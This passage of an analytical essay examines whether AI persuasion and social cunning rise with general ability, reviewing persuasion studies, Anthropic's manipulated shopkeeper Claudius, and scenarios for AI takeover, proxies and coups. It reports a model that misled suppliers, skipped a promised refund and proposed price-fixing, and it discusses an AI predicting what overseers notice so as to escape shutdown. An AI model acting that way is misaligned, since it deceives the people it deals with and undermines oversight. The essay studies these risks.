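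Most of these researchers left out social skill, so although their results may suggest that general intelligence is even more of a single thing in machines than in people, they don't show that social skill is part of it. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the closest tasks were judging whether a film review was favourable and whether an online comment was toxic. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests was social. Haznitrama and colleagues added three psychological tests, but these involved completing patterns, searching boxes for tokens and sorting cards. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over whether there is one factor or three partly to test sets that cover too few kinds of ability.

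Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a 2025 analysis in which one dimension captured about half of the variation in benchmark scores. The benchmarks with the most weight in that dimension tested science, programming and competition mathematics. One of the others, SimpleBench, includes some trick questions about social situations, but nothing that requires a model to influence anyone.

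Models that scored high on a second, weaker dimension were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This dimension was named "Claudiness" because most of the top scorers were versions of Claude.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, so a company that improves it improves all of a model's skills. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so companies work to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

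If the contingent explanation is right, AI systems will become socially skilled only if someone pays to develop that skill. Companies that sell chatbots, AI companions and sales agents have good reason to make them charming, but less reason to make them able to manage a ten-year conspiracy.

### Why unrelated skills can correlate

Social understanding and general ability can rise together across successive generations of AI models even if neither improves the other. Similarly, shoe size correlates with spelling among schoolchildren of different ages, because older children have bigger feet and have spent more years at school.

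The next table gives invented scores in mathematics and social skill for twelve models from three generations. Both skills improve by 20 points per generation, for unrelated reasons.

| Generation | Model A (maths, social) | Model B | Model C | Model D | Correlation within the generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25, 25 | 25, 35 | 35, 25 | 35, 35 | 0 |
| Second | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 | 0 |
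| Third | 65, 65 | 65, 75 | 75, 65 | 75, 75 | 0 |

Among models of the same generation, mathematical skill doesn't help to predict social skill. Across all twelve models, though, the two have a correlation of 0.91, and a researcher analysing the scores would find that a single factor accounts for 96% of the variation.

Real benchmarks have this problem too. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that models released far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any test. METR's time-horizon results, for instance, cover models from 2019 to 2025. Krakauer makes the same point about the general factor and also looks at models from each period separately. The average correlation among four benchmarks was 0.90 for the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.43 for the four models from September 2024 onwards. The drop could mean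 that models are becoming more specialised, but four models are far too few to be sure.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.64 among scores on 19 tasks across 4,395 models. Bigger models tend to do better at everything, so Kearns adjusted each score for model size, and the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains only part of the correlation. But the 4,395 models share just 64 basic designs, and closely related models may resemble one another because their makers used similar training methods and data.

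Two of Kearns's tasks have some social content. One is to spot sarcasm, and the other is to pick the funniest one-letter change to the name of a film or band. Model size predicted success best on the humour task and worst on a logic puzzle about who is lying. The ability to judge humour may therefore improve with size more reliably than some kinds of formal reasoning, at least among these fairly small models.

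Comparing models from the same period, or models trained with the same amount of computing power, would remove much of the effect. The nine models that Lv and colleagues tested all came out in 2025, so they allow a rough comparison. Both the questions and the conversations are supposed to measure emotional intelligence, but the correlation between the models' ranks on the two, calculated from the published averages, is −0.32 in English and −0.30 in Chinese. With only nine models, these values could easily arise by chance, though a strong positive relationship would probably have been visible.

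The leading models of a single year differ much less in general ability than models from 2019 and 2025 do, so the effect of general ability on social understanding may be hard to see among them, just as the effect of height is hard to see among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall.

A better test would be an experiment. Researchers could take one model, further train a copy of it only on proofs and programs, and compare the two at reading, persuading and deceiving people. If the copy did better at all three, its new reasoning ability must have carried over to social tasks. The closest existing result is the gap between ordinary and reasoning models in MindGames, where the extra reasoning helped only when the model had already been told what the target believed.

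The cause of the correlation matters less for predicting when AI systems will become socially skilled, because both skills will arrive if companies keep improving both. It matters a lot to anyone who hopes to build an AI that is brilliant at science and harmless as a manipulator. That would be much easier if the two skills rise together only because companies work on both than if they depend on the same underlying ability.

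### A shopkeeper that was easy to fool

Social cunning also includes noticing when someone else is using it. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The Decoder reports that Claudius chose the products, set the prices and managed the stock. It could search the web and message customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service.

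Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. But employees tested what they could get from it for fun, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that they goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. In its review of the first phase, Anthropic wrote that "we would not hire Claudius".

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking customers and orders, and appointed a second AI, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London and began to make money. The Decoder credits better software and more bureaucracy for the improvement, but adds that people could still manipulate the system. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who had one of the machines in their newsroom, talked Claudius into giving away its stock. They also used forged documents to convince it that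 the board had restricted Seymour Cash's powers.

A human shopkeeper might also have struggled with dozens of clever customers who could try again every day and risked nothing by failing. Most people would soon have become suspicious or angry, however. Claudius may have lacked the capability to tell that customers were exploiting it, or it may have been too eager to please them, a propensity that post-training encourages. Anthropic's shop wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations. One way to do so would be to show the same conversations to another copy of the model and ask whether the customer was taking advantage.

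In either case, bureaucratic rules protect a shopkeeper, since a rule against selling below cost works even if the AI believes every story it hears. A second AI is a weaker safeguard if it is built on a similar model, because a story that fools one may well fool the other. A hospital that let an AI draft its budget would face the same problem, because department heads would soon learn which stories got them money.

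AI agents were also friendly to each other in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where agents represented both sides of a sale. One agent expressed delight that "19 orbs of possibility" would go to "a fellow Claude" and called this "cosmically correct", whereas the warehouse negotiator would have hidden her delight until she had agreed on a price.

Later models have been less generous in simulations. In February 2026 Andon Labs, the company that helped Anthropic run the shop, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any earlier model in its simulated vending business. That model was only about a year newer than the one that had supplied Anthropic's employees with tungsten cubes. Opus 4.6 misled suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. When other AI models ran competing machines, it proposed fixing prices together.

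## How persuasive AI systems are, and what makes them more so

An AI system that is easy to fool, like Anthropic's shopkeeper, may still be good at changing other people's minds. Researchers can test this by asking people their opinions before and after they talk to an AI. One of the largest such studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The text conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

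Participants rated how much they agreed with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. If, for example, the people who talked to the AI average 50 afterwards and a control group that had no persuasive conversation averages 41, the persuasive effect is 9 points. The control group is needed because people's answers drift even when nobody is trying to change them.

GPT-4o moved opinion more through conversation (about 9 points) than through a 200-word message (6.1 points). A smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

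### Four ways to make a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared how model scale, post-training, prompting and personalisation affect persuasiveness. The table gives the persuasive effect without each change and the gain from making it.

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
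| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same method, companies' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The gain from scale was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, scale made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which outsiders believe are considerably larger. It also outscored the August 2024 version by 3.5 points. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a company would need about 160 times as much to gain that much from scale alone.

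OpenAI has not explained what changed between the two versions, so the update may also have improved skills that have little to do with persuasion. The researchers' own post-training is better evidence because they aimed it only at persuasion. They first trained open models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this did not measurably change how persuasive the models were. They then used 56,283 other conversations to train a second AI, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

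Hackenburg and colleagues report in the study's preprint that this method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method helped companies' models much less, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

Personalisation had a surprisingly small effect. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes also details such as age and party, but no method of using this information added more than a point. For an earlier paper, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of the pairs where the two sides differed in persuasiveness.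 In an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the researchers withdrew their claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with this information than without it. Each group was small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

### Facts and falsehoods

The researchers also tested eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best. Two strategies did worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks people about their experiences and listens without judging.

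Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was prompted to use facts. Its newer post-training made it more persuasive but about 13 percentage points less accurate. Combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training gave an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

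The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large open model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The falsehoods probably appear because a model that has to produce dozens of supporting facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones. Listeners don't penalise the model for this, and in a later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, how often a persuader said false things was almost unrelated to whether people felt it had lied to them.

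Manipulative tactics were not reliably effective either. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations. A model may use guilt mainly on people who are already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

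The same experiments suggest that no single score can describe how persuasive a model is. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure. Gemini 3 Pro was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where on one measure the version without instructions to manipulate did worse than static cards. Akbulut and colleagues' health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, so they were hard to beat. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found larger effects on health topics than on politics, so the order of subjects may depend on the experiment.

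### Persuasion and general ability

In the *Levers* experiments, the largest models were not the most persuasive, and training aimed at persuasion made a substantial difference. This suggests that persuasion does not depend only on general ability. A company could make a model more persuasive without making it any better at mathematics, so superhuman persuasion could arrive early if somebody paid for the training.

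Someone who thinks social skill is part of general intelligence can reply that a model needs wide knowledge to fill a conversation with relevant facts. When post-training was the same, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. The small Llama model also had help from a much larger one, because the reward model that chose which of its replies to send was a version of GPT-4o. Post-training can also improve general ability, since companies use it to teach models to reason.

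An earlier experiment by the same group helps explain when general ability matters. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 short messages on American political issues, written by 24 models, in a survey of 25,982 people. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were probably more than twenty times larger. Bigger models did better mainly because they more often wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the side they were assigned. Once the researchers accounted for this, size no longer made a significant difference.

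General ability may therefore work partly like a threshold. A short message requires only competent writing, which most recent models can produce. In a long conversation, knowledge and quick replies to objections also matter, so scale still helps, though less than good training does. This fits the view that persuasion is partly separate from general ability much better than the view that the two are unrelated.

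In these experiments, the models rely mostly on one part of social cunning, the ability to explain, and benefit little from knowing whom they are talking to. In the MindGames experiments, o3 likewise persuaded people while asking them hardly any questions. The warehouse negotiator has to find out that the seller needs money by the end of the month, and political persuasion experiments barely test that skill.

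### AI against people who are trying to win

Comparisons of how persuasive AI and humans are mean little if the humans aren't trying. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues therefore paid people to persuade others during a ten-question quiz. On each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

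In 67.5% of cases, quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was wider when the persuaders argued for wrong answers, which quiz takers chose 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70% of questions right, compared with 55% when Claude tried to mislead them. DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, but it was better at misleading people.

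The 2025 meta-analysis found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, but most of its experiments predate the current models. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues gave humans a better chance by recruiting 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. They lost to the AI. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

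| Persuader | Effect (points) | Words per reply | Seconds before replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 54 | 95 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 59 | 110 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 | 55 | 92 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 | 294 | less than 1 |

Random members of the public managed 4.7 points and professional canvassers 6.9. The researchers estimated the persuasiveness of each of the 275 debaters and members of the public, and none matched the AI's average.

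The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them, so most of its lead seems to come from producing information quickly, and little from cunning. Human persuaders who relied on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

The advantage may also be smaller in speech. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking, while people usually speak at around 150. An administrator who talks to the chair of the hospital committee over lunch doesn't have to type, and an AI with a voice can't usefully talk faster than the chair can listen. The chair may also trust an administrator he has known for years, whereas everyone in the experiment debated strangers.

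### How many people change their minds, and for how long

In the experiments with debaters and members of the public, a shift of 13 points meant that about 48 of every 100 people who opposed a policy would support it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 after talking to a human persuader. A few would presumably have switched anyway, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

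Most of the effect fades within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the *Levers* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the people who were persuaded return to their old views at the same rates, the original 48 would shrink to about 17 to 20 after a month and about 7 after five to ten months.

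Some beliefs may stay changed for longer. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes conversations with GPT-4 that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 21%, a reduction that was still present two months later. A person who learns why a conspiracy theory is false may not hear the case for it again, whereas people regularly hear both sides of a political argument.

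Preferences between candidates seem harder to change than opinions on policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI advocates during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is small compared with the effects on policy opinions, but Lin and colleagues found larger effects than video adverts typically have. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects didn't depend on secrecy.

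Current models will also readily try to persuade people when asked. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) asked four leading models from 2025 to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage, and they complied in every conversation.

### From a survey answer to a decision

Research on human campaigns gives reason to expect AI persuasion to have small effects outside experiments. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that contact from American campaigns, such as door-knocking and leaflets, changes hardly anybody's choice of candidate in a general election. But in an earlier experiment, they found that ten-minute doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

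The main obstacle to persuading voters is that most people don't want to discuss politics with a stranger, and AI doesn't remove it. Participants in the experiments were paid for their attention. When a campaign in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Even if every reply had led to a full conversation with an effect of 12.9 points, the average effect across everyone texted would have been about 0.2 points. That might decide a very close election if the vote took place soon afterwards.

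Companies that run popular chatbots have much less trouble getting attention, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to their models every week. A model that used those conversations for its own purposes would have the same advantage. But people can become wary of a model. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) tested ChatGPT's ability to correct misconceptions about economics and found that it was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A model's opponents could exploit this by warning people about the model in advance.

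People who change their opinion may not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get British adults to sign real petitions, which required giving a name and email address on another website. In the second of two experiments, the AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

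However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of models and conversation types, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was only 0.05. The prompt to use facts, which is very effective at changing opinions, produced the fewest extra signatures of eight strategies, at 16 per 100 people. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies produced about 24, and one that had people plan exactly when and how they would act produced 21. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

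This makes it harder to infer real influence from opinion surveys. An AI may be worse at winning over opponents than at getting supporters to act, or the reverse. Signing a petition also takes little effort. When the same researchers let participants raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, the AI added an average of only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer significant when one petition about child poverty was excluded.

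Results on donations are mixed too. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with professional canvassers, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the effects of the AI and the canvassers on giving were no longer detectable.

Institutions add further obstacles, but they also need only a few people to agree. Suppose all seven members of the hospital committee oppose a proposal, and each is as easy to persuade as the people in the experiments. An AI with a 48% chance of converting each member, independently of the others, would have a 46% chance of winning at least four votes. A human persuader with a 30% chance per member would have only a 13% chance. A moderate advantage with individuals can become a large one in a committee.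 But if the vote took place ten months later, when each member had a 7% chance of still being a convert, the AI's chance would fall below one in a thousand.

The calculation probably overestimates how persuasive the AI would be, even for an immediate vote. Committee members know the subject, hear from rivals who want the same money and will be affected by the result. They also talk to one another, so one sceptic could win back several members the AI had persuaded. The chair might accept every argument the AI makes and still vote against the proposal because he has promised the money to someone else. None of the experiments tested whether an AI could get an official to break a promise, spend a large budget or risk a career.

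### Repeated contact

An AI with regular access to the committee could talk to its members again on the morning of the vote. How quickly persuasion fades matters less if the persuader can keep coming back.

Suppose 40% of a conversation's effect remains after a month, the effect fades by the same proportion each week, and each conversation adds the same amount. One conversation a month would eventually produce a shift about 1.7 times as large as a single conversation, and one a week would produce a shift nearly five times as large. If an AI moved people by 9 points per conversation, weekly conversations would eventually move them by more than 40 points, which seems implausible for most people on most subjects. Further conversations must add less at some point, but researchers have hardly begun to find out when.

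The experiments so far mostly involve one or a few short conversations between strangers. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings still to be studied. Barnes expected an AI's influence in these settings to resemble that of a charismatic partner. Months of conversation would also give an AI time to learn about someone, so personalisation might matter more than when a model is given a few facts about a stranger.

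Repetition can also work against the persuader. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of human persuaders but lost about one point of that lead with each question, which would leave about 4 by the tenth. After people had stuck to a correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders lost no trust in the same situation.

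This suggests that people notice when an AI gives them bad advice, at least when they already know the right answer. But Claude had to argue for the wrong answer on about half the questions, so it had little chance to build a good reputation. A companion that gave sound advice for a year before misleading its user once would be much harder to catch.

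## Which abilities each threat scenario requires, and which are tested

Threat models differ in the abilities they require, so whether social cunning comes with general intelligence matters more for some than for others. For example, an AI companion that wins someone's trust over a year and then misleads them needs different abilities from an AI that breaks into a bank's computers.

### Five scenarios

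In the table, an ability is required if the scenario would probably fail without it, helpful if it would improve the chance of success, and unnecessary if it would make little difference. The ratings cover the AI's own abilities, not those of the people it works with or for. Technical skill includes programming, engineering and ordinary expert work such as accounting.

| Scenario | Technical skill | Reading people | Persuasion | Long-range planning |
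|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI seizes power by its own plan | Required | Required | Helpful | Required |
| An AI works through human proxies | Helpful | Required | Required | Helpful |
| People use AI for mass political persuasion | Unnecessary | Helpful | Required | Unnecessary |
| A small group uses AI labour to take over a state | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| People gradually hand over control | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |

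An AI that seizes power by its own plan can't count on willing human helpers, so it needs the technical skill to break into computers, design weapons or improve itself. It needs long-range planning because people will react to what it does. It also has to understand its overseers well enough to predict what they will notice, since they would probably shut it down if it guessed wrong. Persuasion would help but isn't required. Bostrom imagined an AI persuading its gatekeepers to release it, but an AI that had found a security flaw could escape without their help.

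An AI that works through human proxies has to persuade people to help it and read them well enough to avoid those who would betray it. Technical skill and planning are helpful but not required, because the proxies can supply both. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagined several talented people becoming attached to a likeable but not necessarily clever AI. They might improve it, discredit its opponents and introduce it to a politician, perhaps without any prompting. The AI's main role would be to give them a reason to trust one another. The reader added that people with the most useful skills, such as security experts and engineers, seemed surprisingly resistant to such attachments. An AI that planned badly would also have little control over its proxies once they had won.

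When people use AI for mass political persuasion, they choose the goal and plan the campaign, so the AI has to persuade but doesn't need to plan for months or do any engineering. The ability to read people is helpful but not required, since personal information about the listener added very little to the AI's effect in the large British experiments.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe how a small group, or even one person, could take over a state. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems that could fight and run offices would remove the need for this cooperation.

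Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him alone. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later use. Or a few officials could get exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at weapons design, hacking, planning and persuasion. The AI needs technical skill in all three cases, because it has to do the work of people who might refuse. Social skill and planning also help, but coup leaders usually have some of both, and they have fewer soldiers to win over if AI replaces some of them.

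Gradual handover requires AI that does ordinary work well enough for institutions to delegate it. Being good at judging what a committee wants would speed this up. So would skill at planning, because institutions might then delegate strategy as well as routine tasks. But people could lose much of their influence even if AI only took over short tasks, one at a time. This scenario has the same marks as a coup because both depend on AI doing work that people do now, though a coup also requires somebody to intend it.

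These marks are judgements, and they don't show how much of each ability a scenario requires. A mass campaign might succeed with an AI that persuades no better than a human canvasser but costs far less, whereas an AI acting alone might have to fool security experts for months.

### When abilities come together and when they don't

TakeOverBench's scenario *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI that combines communication, social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) and long-range planning. TakeOverBench argues that such takeovers become possible once AI has all the dangerous capabilities on its list. How likely AI is to have them all depends on whether the capabilities tend to arrive together.

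Suppose a scenario needs three abilities, and each has an even chance of existing in AI systems by some date. If the abilities are independent, the chance that all three exist by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If they always appear together, it is 0.5. Two forecasters could therefore agree about each ability and still differ by a factor of four on the chance that all three exist.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. If each ability depends on an underlying score that follows a bell curve, and each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the chance of having all three abilities is 1/8 + 3 arcsin(ρ)/(4π), with the arcsine in radians. For a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.25.

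| How the three abilities are related | Chance that all three exist | Chance that at least one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the abilities are separate, a scenario that needs all of them is less likely to become possible, but there is a greater chance that at least one scenario needing a single ability will. Suppose one scenario requires only persuasion, another only hacking and a third only planning, and that an AI has a 0.5 chance of developing each ability. The chance that at least one of these scenarios becomes possible is 0.875 if the abilities are independent, compared with 0.5 if they always come together. Someone who worries mainly about an AI's own takeover plan therefore has more reason to hope that the abilities are separate than someone who worries equally about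 propaganda, cyberattacks and bad strategic advice.

Whether the abilities are separate also affects how much warning people get. Suppose each of three abilities is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. If they arrive independently, the first comes after 2.5 years on average and the last after 7.5. People would have about five years to study AI systems with only some of the abilities, such as superb persuaders that plan poorly. If the abilities arrive together, they come after five years on average, and people have no time to study one without the others.

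### Replacing a missing ability

These calculations assume that the AI must have every ability itself, but an AI that was bad with people could hire a lobbyist.

If money or help can always make up for one missing ability, the scenario needs only two of the three. If the abilities are independent and each has a 0.5 chance of being present, four of the eight equally likely combinations include at least two. The chance of having enough abilities is then 0.5, the same as if the three always came together. If money or help makes up for a missing ability only half of the time, the chance is the 0.125 chance of having all three plus half of the 0.375 chance of having exactly two, or about 0.31.

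Persuasion may be the easiest ability to replace. Advertisers and lobbyists sell it legally, and they don't need to know what it is ultimately for. Bribes can partly replace it, as Cortés's gold did among the soldiers sent to arrest him. An AI could also pass its conversations to a specialised model. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o just by choosing its replies well.

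Information about a person can replace some of the skill needed to read them. In the MindGames experiments, o3 did far better against the computer program when it could see the program's information and goals. An AI with stolen personnel files might therefore not need to be good at asking questions.

Planning is harder to buy, because a hired planner has to know the goal. Technical work is in between, since a contractor can write one part of a program without seeing the rest. An AI might also build the missing ability itself, which Bostrom called indirect reach.

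An AI that relies on human helpers risks exposure. If it has 20 accomplices who each have a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 64%. Davidson and colleagues' scenario is especially worrying because AI workers would replace the human helpers who might report the AI.

Replacement can also take a long time. Another reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a brilliant persuader would do with power if it couldn't run the economy without people. Someone replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, wait for them to build robots that could do the work, and then take over. Its technical weakness would delay the takeover but not prevent it, though people could change their minds while it waited.

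A company that hopes to make a scientific AI safe by keeping it socially inept would therefore also need to stop it from spending money, hiring people or calling on other models without permission.

### What companies and the EU cover

The main AI companies publish policies that name dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards a model needs once it has them. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary policy and a separate document about their legal obligations.

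| Document | Date of version | Manipulation or persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Removed from the tracked risks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Included, but without capability levels |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | April 2026 | One "exploratory" capability level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 | No capability level |
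| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Included, with capability levels |

In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. Its highest level of concern for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and set five criteria for the risks the company tracks. There must be a plausible way for the capability to cause harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also not already be possible with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

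OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. It argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. It said it would address the rest by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

The last criterion may be the main obstacle, because persuasion usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. But this reasoning fits ordinary propaganda better than the extreme model that OpenAI described in 2023. A model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests could presumably persuade an officer to misuse a weapon, and a rebuttal could not undo the result. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticised the removal. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the new framework as a whole, with some praising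 its clearer categories.

OpenAI kept studying some parts of social cunning. One of its research categories is the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, including tricking people when necessary. Another covers deception that undermines safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to develop the framework further. The paper focuses mainly on hacking, monitoring and alignment, and does not mention persuasion.

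Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the 2026 version, a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably follow. The company calls this level exploratory because research on harmful manipulation is so new. It recommends the same protection against theft as for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It considers stronger protection unjustified because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

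The evidence that persuasion fades within months supports this. But slowness is less reassuring when there is a deadline, because a shift in opinion that lasts a week can decide an election, and the new government may stay in power for years.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said the company didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments. The 2026 version still has no level for persuasion. Where people rely heavily on AI systems that could commit sabotage, it instead recommends evidence that the systems lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users.

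The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The concern is that persuasion, deception or personalised targeting could distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe and do, and so undermine democracy and fundamental rights. The code is voluntary, and companies can use their compliance with it as evidence, though not conclusive proof, that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

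OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of the EU's code and a Californian law. The framework lists harmful manipulation, but OpenAI says its approach is at an early stage. It also thinks many of these risks are easier to manage by monitoring how people use a model than by testing it before release. Anthropic also covers manipulation in its compliance framework. Neither company sets a level for manipulation in its voluntary policies, which suggests that the EU's code has made some difference.

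Monitoring is a sensible defence against mass campaigns, because thousands of accounts pushing the same message leave a pattern. It would work less well in the hospital committee example, where a private conversation that changes the chair's mind would look like ordinary use. Companies also can't monitor people who run an open model on their own computers. All the examples in OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation concern public opinion and democratic processes, but an AI working through human proxies might need to influence only a few people.

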